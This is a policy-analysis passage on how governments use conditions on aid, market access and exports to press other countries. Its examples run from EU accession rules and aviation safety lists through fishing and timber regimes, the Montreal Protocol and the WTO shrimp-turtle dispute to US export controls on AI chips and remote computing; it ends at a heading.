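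The Growth Plan for the Western Balkans, which the EU launched in 2023, adds money. Each government agrees on a list of reforms with the Commission and receives a payment for each step it completes. The Commission can withhold the payment for a missed step and may give the money to another country, much as Svensson proposed for aid. The plan offers about €6 billion in grants and loans up to 2027, or roughly €350 per inhabitant, compared with about €1,700 in the 2026 deal with Hungary. Marović and Barbullushi also criticise the plan's separation from the accession talks, since a country can earn its payments while its judicial reforms stall.

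Neither tool determines what happens after accession. Some proposals would admit countries in stages or temporarily withhold the veto from new members. Marović and Barbullushi object that this could create a permanent second class of member. They argue that Article 7 failed because it depends on a political decision by the other governments, not because members have equal rights.

One proposal is to write lasting conditions into future EU accession treaties. The European Commission would keep assessing a few essentials, namely independent courts and prosecutors, action against corruption, and media freedom. If a country slipped back, a qualified majority of member states could suspend part of its funding or its participation in areas such as Schengen. The country would keep its vote. The candidate would accept these terms before joining, when it has most to gain, and one sympathetic government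 could not block the penalty later.

The precedents give the proposal only limited support. Croatia's clause worked while the EU could still delay the country's entry, so it does not show that a clause would restrain a full member. The penalties would also have to be large, because Hungary already faced losing billions of euros by a qualified majority vote, and Orbán accepted the loss.

Deciding when to impose the penalty would be harder still. A treaty can set a date for closing a reactor, but a government can weaken a court gradually through many minor appointments, each lawful. A trigger based on a single law would be easy to evade, while a general judgement about judicial independence would restore the discretion that caused the dispute over Hungary's €10.2 billion. One compromise would be to name specific acts in advance, such as dismissing judges before their terms end or ignoring a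 final court ruling, and automatically suspend a fixed share of funds until the government reverses them.

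## Setting standards as a condition of entry to a market

An importing government can threaten to turn away each new shipment, whereas the EU can no longer threaten to refuse membership once a country has joined. Market-entry rules could also apply to AI models, but the longest track records are in aviation, fishing, timber and ozone-depleting chemicals.

### How market access differs from aid

Suppose a country sells $100 million of shrimp a year to a strict market and could sell the same shrimp elsewhere for $85 million. A ban would cost it $15 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, losing that sum every year forever is equivalent to losing $150 million today, so the ban is as strong an incentive as a grant of that size, and the importing government pays nothing. But if other buyers would pay $98 million, the ban would cost only $2 million a year, even though the original trade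 was worth $100 million.

Officials who run an import rule have no budget to spend before the end of the year, so they avoid one of the pressures that led aid agencies to pay even when conditions weren't met. They face other pressures, because supermarkets and factories at home want the goods and a ban can put people who broke no rule out of work.

Losing market access hurts exporters first, and they are often well organised and may press their own government to meet the standard. A minister who used to fight the whole fishing industry may then gain the support of part of it. But exporters want access, so they will settle for formal compliance if the importer accepts it.

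### American ratings of foreign aviation authorities

The United States began examining foreign aviation authorities in 1992. Its safety regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), puts a country in Category 1 if it meets international standards and in Category 2 if it does not. The rating applies to the country's aviation authority, not its airlines. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, FAA inspectors assess eight elements of oversight defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. These include the country's aviation law, the training of its inspectors and whether it resolves the safety problems they find.

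Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers (code-sharing). Rosenkrans (2011) reports in *Delving into IOSA* that a government with an air safety agreement goes into Category 2 automatically if it does not admit inspectors within 60 days.

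John Barbagallo, the FAA manager responsible for the programme in 2010, said that inspectors gave officials the questions and answers in advance. The government then had to prove that it had applied the standards for a long time, so passing a new law was not enough.

Barbagallo also said that the programme had brought more than 100 countries into compliance because it "has teeth". That number is too high, because the FAA had audited 102 countries by then and 22 of them were in Category 2. About a third of countries had passed their first assessment. If that share held for all 102, the FAA could have moved only about 46 countries from failing to passing.

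In 2010, 80 of 102 countries (78 per cent) passed the FAA's assessment and were rated Category 1. By 2022 the share was 90 per cent, according to the FAA's *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2022). Part of this rise may come from how the FAA keeps its list. Since 2013 it has removed countries whose airlines no longer serve the United States and whose authorities have little contact with the FAA. If it had removed 12 such countries from the 2010 list, all with failing Category 2 ratings, the pass rate would have risen to 89 per cent without any authority improving.

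Individual cases are more convincing. India fell to Category 2 in January 2014 because of failings at its regulator. CAPA's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India’s aviation safety oversight* calls this a major embarrassment and says it hurt Jet Airways more than any other airline. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it about two years later, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Safety News*. Malaysia, which the FAA downgraded in 2019, is listed in Category 1 again in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). Bangladesh, however, was in Category 2 in 2010, 2014 and 2025.

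### The EU's list of banned airlines

Crashes in 2004 and 2005 killed many European passengers and exposed a weakness in national bans on unsafe airlines. When some member states banned one foreign airline, it flew to the nearest airports in states that still admitted it and sent its passengers on by bus, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). The EU has had a single list of banned airlines since 2006.

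The Commission uses ICAO audits, accident reports and inspections of parked aircraft to investigate an airline. The airline has at least 10 working days to reply and can put its case to a committee of national experts. The Commission can then ban the airline or part of its fleet. If it judges a government's oversight inadequate, it can ban every airline that government certifies.

Kazakhstan responded to an EU ban by making air safety a political priority for several years, and the EU eventually lifted it. By June 2018 the airlines of seven countries had come off the EU Air Safety List, but some countries had been on it since 2006. Kyrgyzstan took 20 years to get off the list, as the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) shows.

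The list has grown from 129 airlines in the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) to 154 in November 2026. Tanzania joined the list in June 2025 and accounts for 34 of the names, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026), so the growth doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous. Of the 154 airlines, 126 come from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 12 of which are in Africa.

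Nobody has shown that the American ratings or the EU's bans reduced accidents worldwide. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) found in *International standardization compliance in aviation* that countries' compliance with ICAO standards was associated with their fatality rates. But national income was also associated with fatality rates, and they did not study ratings or bans.

The European Commission points to airport inspections, in which the average score for faults fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018. Airlines probably did become more careful, but the average would have fallen even if none had, because the worst ones no longer flew to Europe and so were no longer inspected there. More countries outside the EU had also begun to contribute inspections.

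A ban protects passengers in Europe immediately but puts little pressure on an airline that flies only between Congolese towns. MyJoyOnline reports that fewer than half a dozen of the African airlines on the list flew to Europe or intended to. In 2010 African airlines lost aircraft in accidents at 12 times the global rate. The list still affects domestic airlines, because insurers charge them more and some countries outside the EU unofficially copy it. Higher costs can make safety improvements harder to afford, which is one reason the EU pays for technical help.

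Politics seems to have affected these decisions less than it affected World Bank payments, although the evidence is thin. Israel and Ukraine were both in the FAA's Category 2 in December 2010, so good relations with the United States did not guarantee a pass. The FAA does face pressure, however. When it tells a government that it plans a new assessment, it now freezes that country's services at their current level, partly to gain "freedom from external pressures to delay".

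In its first 12 years, the EU's expert committee unanimously approved every airline ban the Commission proposed. But the Commission also warns governments privately before it opens an investigation. This gives them time to fix problems without a scandal, but outsiders can't tell whether some governments get more time than others. The Commission's 2026 survey found that 75 per cent of Europeans trust the EU to update the list of banned airlines without political or economic influence. That figure measures the list's reputation, and only 12 per cent check the list before flying.

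### Warning cards for fishing countries

Since 2010 the EU has required a catch certificate for most imported sea fish, in which the country where the boat is registered confirms that the catch was legal. The certificate is unreliable if that country does not know what its boats are doing, so the European Commission also assesses governments. It first talks to them informally, then issues a public warning, known as a yellow card. If the government still does too little, it gets a red card, and the EU bans imports of fish caught by its boats.

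The EU gave Thailand a yellow card in April 2015. Thailand was one of the world's largest seafood exporters, and the EU bought roughly €600 million of its seafood a year. Within months the Thai government passed a new fisheries law with much heavier penalties. The government also required larger boats to carry satellite trackers, set up centres to inspect them as they left and entered port, and limited the transfer of catches between boats at sea. The EU lifted the card in January 2019, and in the same month Thailand ratified the international convention on working conditions in fishing.

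The yellow card explains much of the law's timing and content, but the government was under other pressure too. In 2014 the United States had moved Thailand to the lowest tier of its annual ranking on human trafficking, and journalists had traced seafood caught by enslaved crews to Western shops. The EU's formal test concerned illegal fishing, and labour abuses lasted longer than the problems with tracking boats. Human Rights Watch reported in January 2018 that forced labour was still widespread in the Thai fleet.

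The military government that carried out these reforms could issue decrees without parliament's approval, so boat owners had little chance to block them. Elections followed two months after the EU lifted the card, and the owners regained their influence. In December 2024 the lower house voted to soften penalties and allow more transfers at sea, against the advice of environmental and labour groups. Trackers and port inspections remained, but political support for strict penalties weakened once the danger of a ban seemed to have passed.

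The EU can issue a second card to a country after lifting an earlier warning, as it did with Panama in 2019 and Ghana in 2021. But it has used the cards unevenly. Cambodia and Belize received red cards, while China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet and a long record of illegal fishing, received no card in the scheme's first 15 years. There may be technical reasons for this, but smaller exporters can reasonably suspect that the EU avoids confronting a country that could retaliate.

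### Timber licences in Indonesia

For timber, the EU first tried negotiating with producing countries. Under a voluntary partnership agreement, a country defines what counts as legal timber, tracks logs from the forest to the port and lets auditors check the system. Once the system works, the EU accepts only licensed timber from that country, and importers don't have to investigate its legality themselves. This exemption began saving importers work in 2013, when the EU started requiring such investigations for unlicensed timber.

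Indonesia issued the first licences in November 2016. It required legality certificates for exports to every destination, so mills could not keep their legal logs for Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. No other country issued EU licences for at least the next eight years. Tracking every log is difficult for a weak forest service, and exporters in other countries could sell to buyers who did not ask for papers.

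The arrangement survived a challenge in 2020. In February, Indonesia's trade ministry issued a rule that would have dropped the legality certificate requirement for exports. This put at risk the licences that gave exporters easy access to Europe. Indonesian campaigners, the forestry ministry and some certified companies objected, and the trade ministry withdrew the rule in May, before it took effect. Indonesia had reversed its log export policy several times after the IMF's loans of the 1990s. In 2020, by contrast, it still risked losing easy access to Europe, and some exporters had an interest in keeping the certificate requirement.

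The licences' effect on forests is harder to show. Indonesia lost less primary forest each year after 2016, but the government had also restricted clearing on peatland after severe fires in 2015, and palm oil prices were low for part of the period. A licence also certifies only that the timber is legal, so logs can qualify if the government permitted a company to clear the forest for a plantation.

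### The EU deforestation regulation

The EU Deforestation Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, along with products such as chocolate and furniture. Goods must be produced legally and must not come from land deforested after 2020. The company that first places them on the EU market has to collect the coordinates of the plots where they were produced, assess the risk and file a statement before the goods clear customs. Ireland's draft law on penalties would allow fines of up to €10 million or 4 per cent of a company's EU turnover, according to Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026).

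The regulation had still not begun to apply in early December 2026, because the EU had postponed it twice.

| Decision | Start for large and medium-sized companies | Start for the smallest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original law, 2023 | 30 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| First delay, December 2024 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Second delay, December 2025 | 30 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

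Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, blamed the second delay on operational difficulties and denied any link to the changing political climate, The Grocer reports. In October 2025 the Commission tried to keep that year's deadline for larger companies by simplifying the rules, but some governments found the concessions insufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Anti-‘imported deforestation’ regulation*, and the deadline was postponed by another year.

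Technical trouble can explain a delay, but not all the changes to the regulation's content. The December 2025 deal removed books and newspapers and let companies further down the supply chain simply keep the reference number of the original statement (ESG Today, *EU Parliament, Council Agree to Simplify, Delay Supply Chain Deforestation Law*). In September 2026 the EU also removed cattle hides and leather, though it added instant coffee and some soaps made with palm oil from the end of 2027 (HotNews.ro, *30 decembrie 2026*). Some of these changes are sensible, since newspapers pose little risk to forests. But exporters who spent money to be ready for 2024 have seen competitors avoid that expense for two years, which gives them good reason to wait next time.

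The EU Deforestation Regulation's January 1 start date will probably hold this time. In its 2026 review, the Commission promised companies "legal stability and predictability", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation*. *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026) reports that a briefing for Australian exporters appeared to remove any remaining doubt about the date.

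The regulation also sorts countries by risk, which determines how many companies the authorities check. The high-risk class contains only Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia, all already under EU sanctions. Brazil and Indonesia, where far more tropical forest is at stake, are in the standard class. About 140 countries are low-risk, including every EU member. The ranking avoids a quarrel with important trading partners but does little to focus checks on the countries where the most forest is at stake.

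### The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful treaty of this kind. It required members to cut their use of CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. From 1990, it also banned members from importing these chemicals from non-members. Later bans covered exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports of non-members' goods that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members could avoid the bans by showing that they followed the same limits.

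The pressure on countries outside the treaty grew as others joined. If members buy 20 per cent of the world's refrigerators, a manufacturer in a non-member country can still sell to the other 80 per cent of the market, but once members buy 90 per cent, it has lost most of its customers and most of its suppliers of CFCs. By 2009 every country in the United Nations had joined.

Countries had reasons besides the trade ban to join the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined within two years. The ban had been in the text since 1987 without persuading either of them, so the money evidently mattered. Developing countries also got ten more years to make the cuts, and chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell.

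Taiwan's behaviour is better evidence that the ban worked. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could neither join the treaty nor draw on the fund. It adopted the treaty's limits anyway, most plausibly because its manufacturers needed foreign markets. The ban probably also stopped factories from moving to non-members, which would have undone the cuts made elsewhere. The ban's exact contribution is unknown because most large trading countries joined the treaty before anyone had to enforce the ban against them.

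Near-universal membership of the Montreal Protocol is limited evidence that its trade ban worked, because the 1992 UN climate convention attracted almost every country without one. But the convention required few countries to do anything expensive. The Protocol is remarkable because countries accepted binding cuts and mostly made them, despite some breaches. Smugglers sold CFCs in the United States and Europe in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists reported new emissions of one banned CFC, which they later traced largely to eastern China. Those emissions fell again after the discovery.

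### When dirty goods go to another market

The ozone treaty eventually left exporters with no other market to sell to, but most import rules cover only one market, so exporters can meet them by changing where they send their goods instead of how they make them.

Suppose a country exports 100 shiploads of timber a year, 60 from well-managed forests and 40 from illegal clearing. A strict market buys half of each kind, and the rest of the world buys the other half. The strict market then bans illegal timber.

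| Buyer | Legal, before | Illegal, before | Legal, after | Illegal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict market | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Rest of the world | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

The strict market's imports of illegal timber fall from 20 shiploads to none, and its government can truthfully report complete success, even though the forest loses as many trees as before.

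The rule starts to change production when the strict market needs more legal timber than the country already produces. If the country produced 60 legal shiploads and the strict market bought 80, exporters would have to turn at least 20 illegal shiploads into legal ones or lose those sales. The rule also helps if other buyers pay less for illegal timber, because some clearing then stops being profitable. The deforestation regulation should therefore do more to reduce clearing for cocoa than for Brazilian soy, because the EU buys roughly half of the cocoa traded worldwide, while most Brazilian soy goes to China.

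An importer can prevent this reshuffling by judging the whole country. The aviation lists and fishing cards do this, and Indonesia's certificates covered exports to everyone. But a careful producer in a badly governed country then loses access along with the careless ones. Some exporters try to escape by changing country. The European Commission found that banned airlines had moved their aircraft, managers and staff to another country, and it then investigated the new companies. Boat owners can also register under another flag.

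### Certifiers, small producers and pressure at home

An importing government can't visit every farm or factory, so many regimes rely on private certifiers. The company that needs the certificate usually chooses and pays the certifier. A strict certifier therefore risks losing the customer to a lenient one.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator on an experiment with audits of industrial plants. Under the usual system, in which plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report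 a false pass, and the plants went on to cut their pollution. An import regime could do the same by charging every exporter a fee and assigning certifiers at random.

Better certifiers help only if someone acts on their reports. The airline industry's own audit scheme, which Rosenkrans describes, lets airlines choose their auditors and allows auditors to advise airlines on preparing. Even so, some audits produced more than 400 findings. The scheme's auditors had warned that the internal safety checks at Colgan Air, an American regional airline, were ineffective. Colgan's FAA inspector had no copy of the report, because it belonged to the airline. In February 2009 a Colgan flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, and investigators later thought effective internal checks might have revealed problems in the airline's pilot training records.

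Small producers can lose access even when they meet the standard. If mapping a farm and keeping the records costs $50 a year, that is 0.1 per cent of sales for an estate selling $50,000 of cocoa, but 10 per cent for a family selling $500. A trader may find it cheaper to drop the family than to map its land. The EU now lets its smallest operators file a single declaration, but this mostly helps people who sell directly on the EU market, such as European forest owners. A cocoa farmer in Ivory Coast sells through a trader, who still needs the farm's coordinates. Public funding for mapping would help the farmer more than the single declaration does, and every buyer could use the map.

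The importing government may also back down, as the EU did twice over deforestation. People abroad who want their forests protected cannot vote in the EU, while its importers, farmers and trading partners can all lobby. The aviation rules have held up better, probably because European passengers are at risk and banning a small foreign airline harms few Europeans.

### The shrimp and turtle dispute

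Exporters often complain that environmental rules are protectionism in disguise. The main test of this complaint was a dispute over shrimp. Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles unless their nets contain a turtle excluder device, a grid with an opening through which turtles can escape. The United States required its own boats to use these devices, and in 1989 Congress banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles adequately. The government first applied the law only around the Caribbean, but a lawsuit by environmental groups forced it to extend the ban worldwide in 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

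American shrimpers had a commercial interest in the ban, since it imposed on foreign rivals an expense the Americans already bore, but turtles were also drowning. The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, looked at how the United States had designed and applied the rule and did not try to settle which motive was the true one.

WTO rules normally forbid import bans but allow exceptions, including one for measures that conserve exhaustible natural resources, provided the government restricts its own producers too. In October 1998 the judges ruled that sea turtles counted as such a resource and that the American law met this part of the test. A country may therefore, in principle, restrict imports because of how foreigners produced them.

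Under the second part of the test, a government must not apply its measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries facing similar conditions, or that disguises a restriction on trade. The United States failed this part for several reasons. It required essentially the same programme as its own, even where another method might have protected turtles just as well. It refused shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught with excluder devices. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt but gave the complainants about four months. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to negotiate one with the four Asian complainants. Governments that failed to get certified also received no hearing, no written reasons and no chance to appeal.

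The United States kept the law but changed how it applied it. It accepted comparably effective programmes, admitted individual shipments caught with the devices, offered technical help and opened talks in Asia. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. In 2001 the judges ruled that serious, good-faith efforts to reach one were enough, and they let the ban stand.

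The EU's aviation list looks sound by these tests because it uses standards that the countries themselves accepted through ICAO, gives airlines a hearing and offers help. The deforestation regulation is easier to challenge. It applies to European producers too, which counts in its favour, but exporters in Brazil and Indonesia can point out that every EU country is in the low-risk class and that the EU created lighter duties with its own small forest owners in mind. The EU would have to show that differences in deforestation justify the difference in treatment.

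The ruling also makes it harder to stop exporters from sending their clean goods to one market and their dirty goods to another. Judging a whole country prevents this, but the judges objected when the United States turned away turtle-safe shrimp because of where it came from. A country-wide ban is easier to defend when the government itself is at fault. If an aviation authority cannot inspect aircraft, or a fisheries ministry cannot track boats, the importer has no reliable way to tell safe airlines from unsafe ones or legal fish from illegal.

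Exporters can no longer count on a final ruling in such disputes. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A government that loses before a WTO panel can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing to this body, which now has no judges, unless both sides have agreed to arbitration instead. A large importer therefore faces less legal risk from a badly designed rule than the United States did in 1998, and a small exporter has fewer ways to resist one.

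## Attaching conditions to AI chips and computing power

Import rules work because foreign producers want to sell in a market. A government whose companies make something foreigners badly want can apply similar pressure by blocking exports until the buyer accepts its terms. The United States does this with the chips that developers use to train and run AI models. So far its terms have covered who gets the chips and how well buyers guard them, but hardly whether buyers develop AI safely.

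### Why chips give a government leverage

AI chips are easier to control than software, which can cross a border in seconds, because they are physical goods that fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. Very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant designer, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them. A government can therefore control much of the world's supply by regulating a handful of sellers. American export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, and they still apply when the first buyer transfers the chips to someone else.

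A buyer that breaks its promises after delivery still has the chips, much as Bulgaria still had its reactor grant. But chips become outdated within a few years, so the buyer will usually want another shipment, and the exporting government can approve each one only if the buyer has kept its promises so far.

A government can enforce its conditions faster when companies rent computing power than when they buy chips. Suppose two companies each need 1,000 chips for a year. One buys them, and the other rents time on the same number in a data centre over the internet. Three months later, the government discovers that both have broken its terms. The buyer keeps its chips, but the data centre can cut off the renter that afternoon.

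### Users, security and safe development

A government can attach three kinds of condition to computing power. User conditions restrict who may own the chips or rent time on them. Security conditions cover how owners prevent chips from being diverted to users who are not allowed to have them. They can also cover model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Development conditions would cover how developers test a model and what they do if the tests reveal a danger.

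A data centre could meet every condition on who may use it and how it is secured, and an approved customer could still train a dangerous model there without testing it.

The table lists the main American measures since 2024. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued most of them. None of the measures has a published requirement that developers test their models for danger.

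| Measure | Conditions on users | Conditions on security | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved data centres, 2024 | Operators disclose their customers | Cybersecurity review, inspections | Repealed |
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Limits by country and buyer | Baseline duties for approved operators, licences for some model weights | Never enforced, repealed |
| Gulf approvals, November 2025 | Two named companies | "Rigorous" terms, not disclosed | One of the two now needs no licence |
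| Sales of older chips to China, January 2026 | Buyers screen their own customers | Buyers show adequate procedures | In force |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | List of approved recipients | New applicants' compliance record | In force |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Limits on serving Chinese and some other companies | Customer checks only | In force |

### Approved data centres and the Diffusion Rule

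In October 2023 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, because it feared that companies there would pass them to China. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reports that the following year it offered data centres in these regions a way to receive chips up to a set limit without a licence for each shipment. To qualify, an operator had to disclose its current and potential customers, business activities, cybersecurity and rules on who could enter or log in. It also had to send reports and admit American inspectors, and its government might have to give assurances.

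This was a form of selectivity, but it also gave officials a way to check later.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing to the whole world and began controlling the weights of some advanced models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a general exception allowed chips to go to 18 allies and partners, and limited amounts could go to almost any country not under an American arms embargo. Larger projects elsewhere needed a licence or an approved operator. Approved operators would have had to meet baseline security requirements from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

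Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether its conditions would have worked. Any operator that had paid for guards and audits to qualify lost the expected reward, as did the exporters who prepared early for the EU's deforestation rules.

The announcement also left companies unsure which older rules still applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licences. BIS issued clarifying guidance on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that companies with a parent in China or another restricted country still needed a licence wherever they were located. BIS said this had been the law since 2023, but a licence requirement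 has little effect on buyers who think it has lapsed.

### The Gulf approvals

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), used to work with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips. Around 2024, G42 promised American lawmakers that it would stop buying Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. The promise allowed Microsoft to invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*.

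G42's promise is the best evidence that access to American technology can change a company's behaviour. But it is only one case, and Microsoft's money came with the technology, so the effect of the chips alone is unknown.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and to Humain, a new company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced product. The department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that it would keep monitoring them, according to Observer's *U.S. Approves Advanced Chip Sales to Middle East A.I. Giants* (2025).

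The officials and others who described the deals to reporters would not give the specific security terms. Secrecy can be justified because a public list of a data centre's defences would help a thief, but it also prevents outsiders from learning whether a company has broken its terms and whether the government has forgiven it. The department could have published the categories of requirement, the inspection schedule and the penalty for a breach without revealing sensitive details such as camera locations.

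The approvals came during a visit to Washington by the Saudi crown prince, who announced that planned Saudi investment in the United States would rise from $600 billion to $1 trillion. The UAE had already pledged $1.4 trillion. Some security officials in the administration worried about both countries' links with China. The timing suggests that the two sides were negotiating over more than security, though it doesn't prove that the United States gave the approvals in return for investment.

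Two months later BIS relaxed its policy on China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licences for Nvidia's H200, an older chip, and similar products. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The seller must also certify that the exports will not leave American customers short, a condition that concerns industrial supply rather than security.

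### The UAE's list of approved recipients

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries. By itself, this would have ended the licence requirement for AI chips sent there. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the requirement but exempted the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI) with their subsidiaries.

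Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends on American security and foreign policy interests, including the applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record". The published list sets no limit on how many chips a company may receive and no standard for guarding them, although earlier approvals may still bind some of the companies.

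G42 and Core42 lose their exemption on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. To keep it without a new application, they must "become U.S. companies" by then. An expiry date is useful because the companies must act to keep the exemption, and officials do not have to take the awkward step of revoking it. But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule does not define "become U.S. companies", so G42 cannot tell whether it has to move its headquarters, sell shares to Americans or both.

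Requiring a company to be American is also a rough substitute for requiring it to be secure. Moving to Delaware puts a company's managers within easier reach of American courts, but it does not improve the company's security. The requirement fits a policy that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described to Congress in 2025. Allies could buy AI chips if an approved American operator ran the data centre and the cloud service that used it, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

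### The remote access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them abroad. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other American cloud providers. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, some of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That was as much capacity as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

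BIS released a rule on this trade on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). Restricted companies are those with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

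A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so 758 H100s would exceed the limit of 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) does the same calculation for newer Nvidia chips and finds that 334 B200s or 223 B300s would exceed the limit.

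The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, not to the size of the data centre. An operator with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without triggering the rule, but not 800. Sites that share their work over a network count as one, so the operator cannot avoid the limit by renting out 400 chips at each of two linked sites.

The November threshold is low. The Diffusion Rule would have let most customers buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. If each of the 35,000 GB300s approved for G42 counts as one B300, at about 54,000 TPP, the company's 2025 allowance was nearly 160 times the threshold.

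#### What suppliers and data centres must check

A chip supplier has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the data centre a reason to provide the information. American aviation officials create a similar incentive by downgrading countries that do not admit their inspectors.

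Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after it has received its chips, the change requires a licence. Data centres that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. Computing used only to recommend products or content, as shopping sites and social media do, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

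BIS will judge applications case by case. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained which factors it will consider, or what happens to a data centre that applies but has no licence when the 90 days end. An operator deciding whether to drop a Chinese customer or apply for a licence therefore has little idea of its chances of approval.

#### Five more countries

Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies and their subsidiaries there are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS had drafted restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025, so buyers had about 16 months to import chips before BIS issued the rule.

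BIS will consider each government's export controls and its cooperation with American officials when deciding on licences for these five countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Like the EU's warnings to fishing countries, this puts some pressure on governments as well as companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. In mid-November Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. American pressure is a likely reason, though Malaysia has dozens of new data centres on its grid and so has its own reasons to want those figures.

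#### What the rule repealed

The same rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS removed the control on model weights, the country groups and the programme for approved data centres. The 2024 programme was the most detailed public example of offering chips in return for good security, and BIS has not replaced it. The operator of a data centre in Brazil now has to show that it knows its customers, but under no general American rule can it get more chips by protecting its servers better.

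#### Doubts about the law

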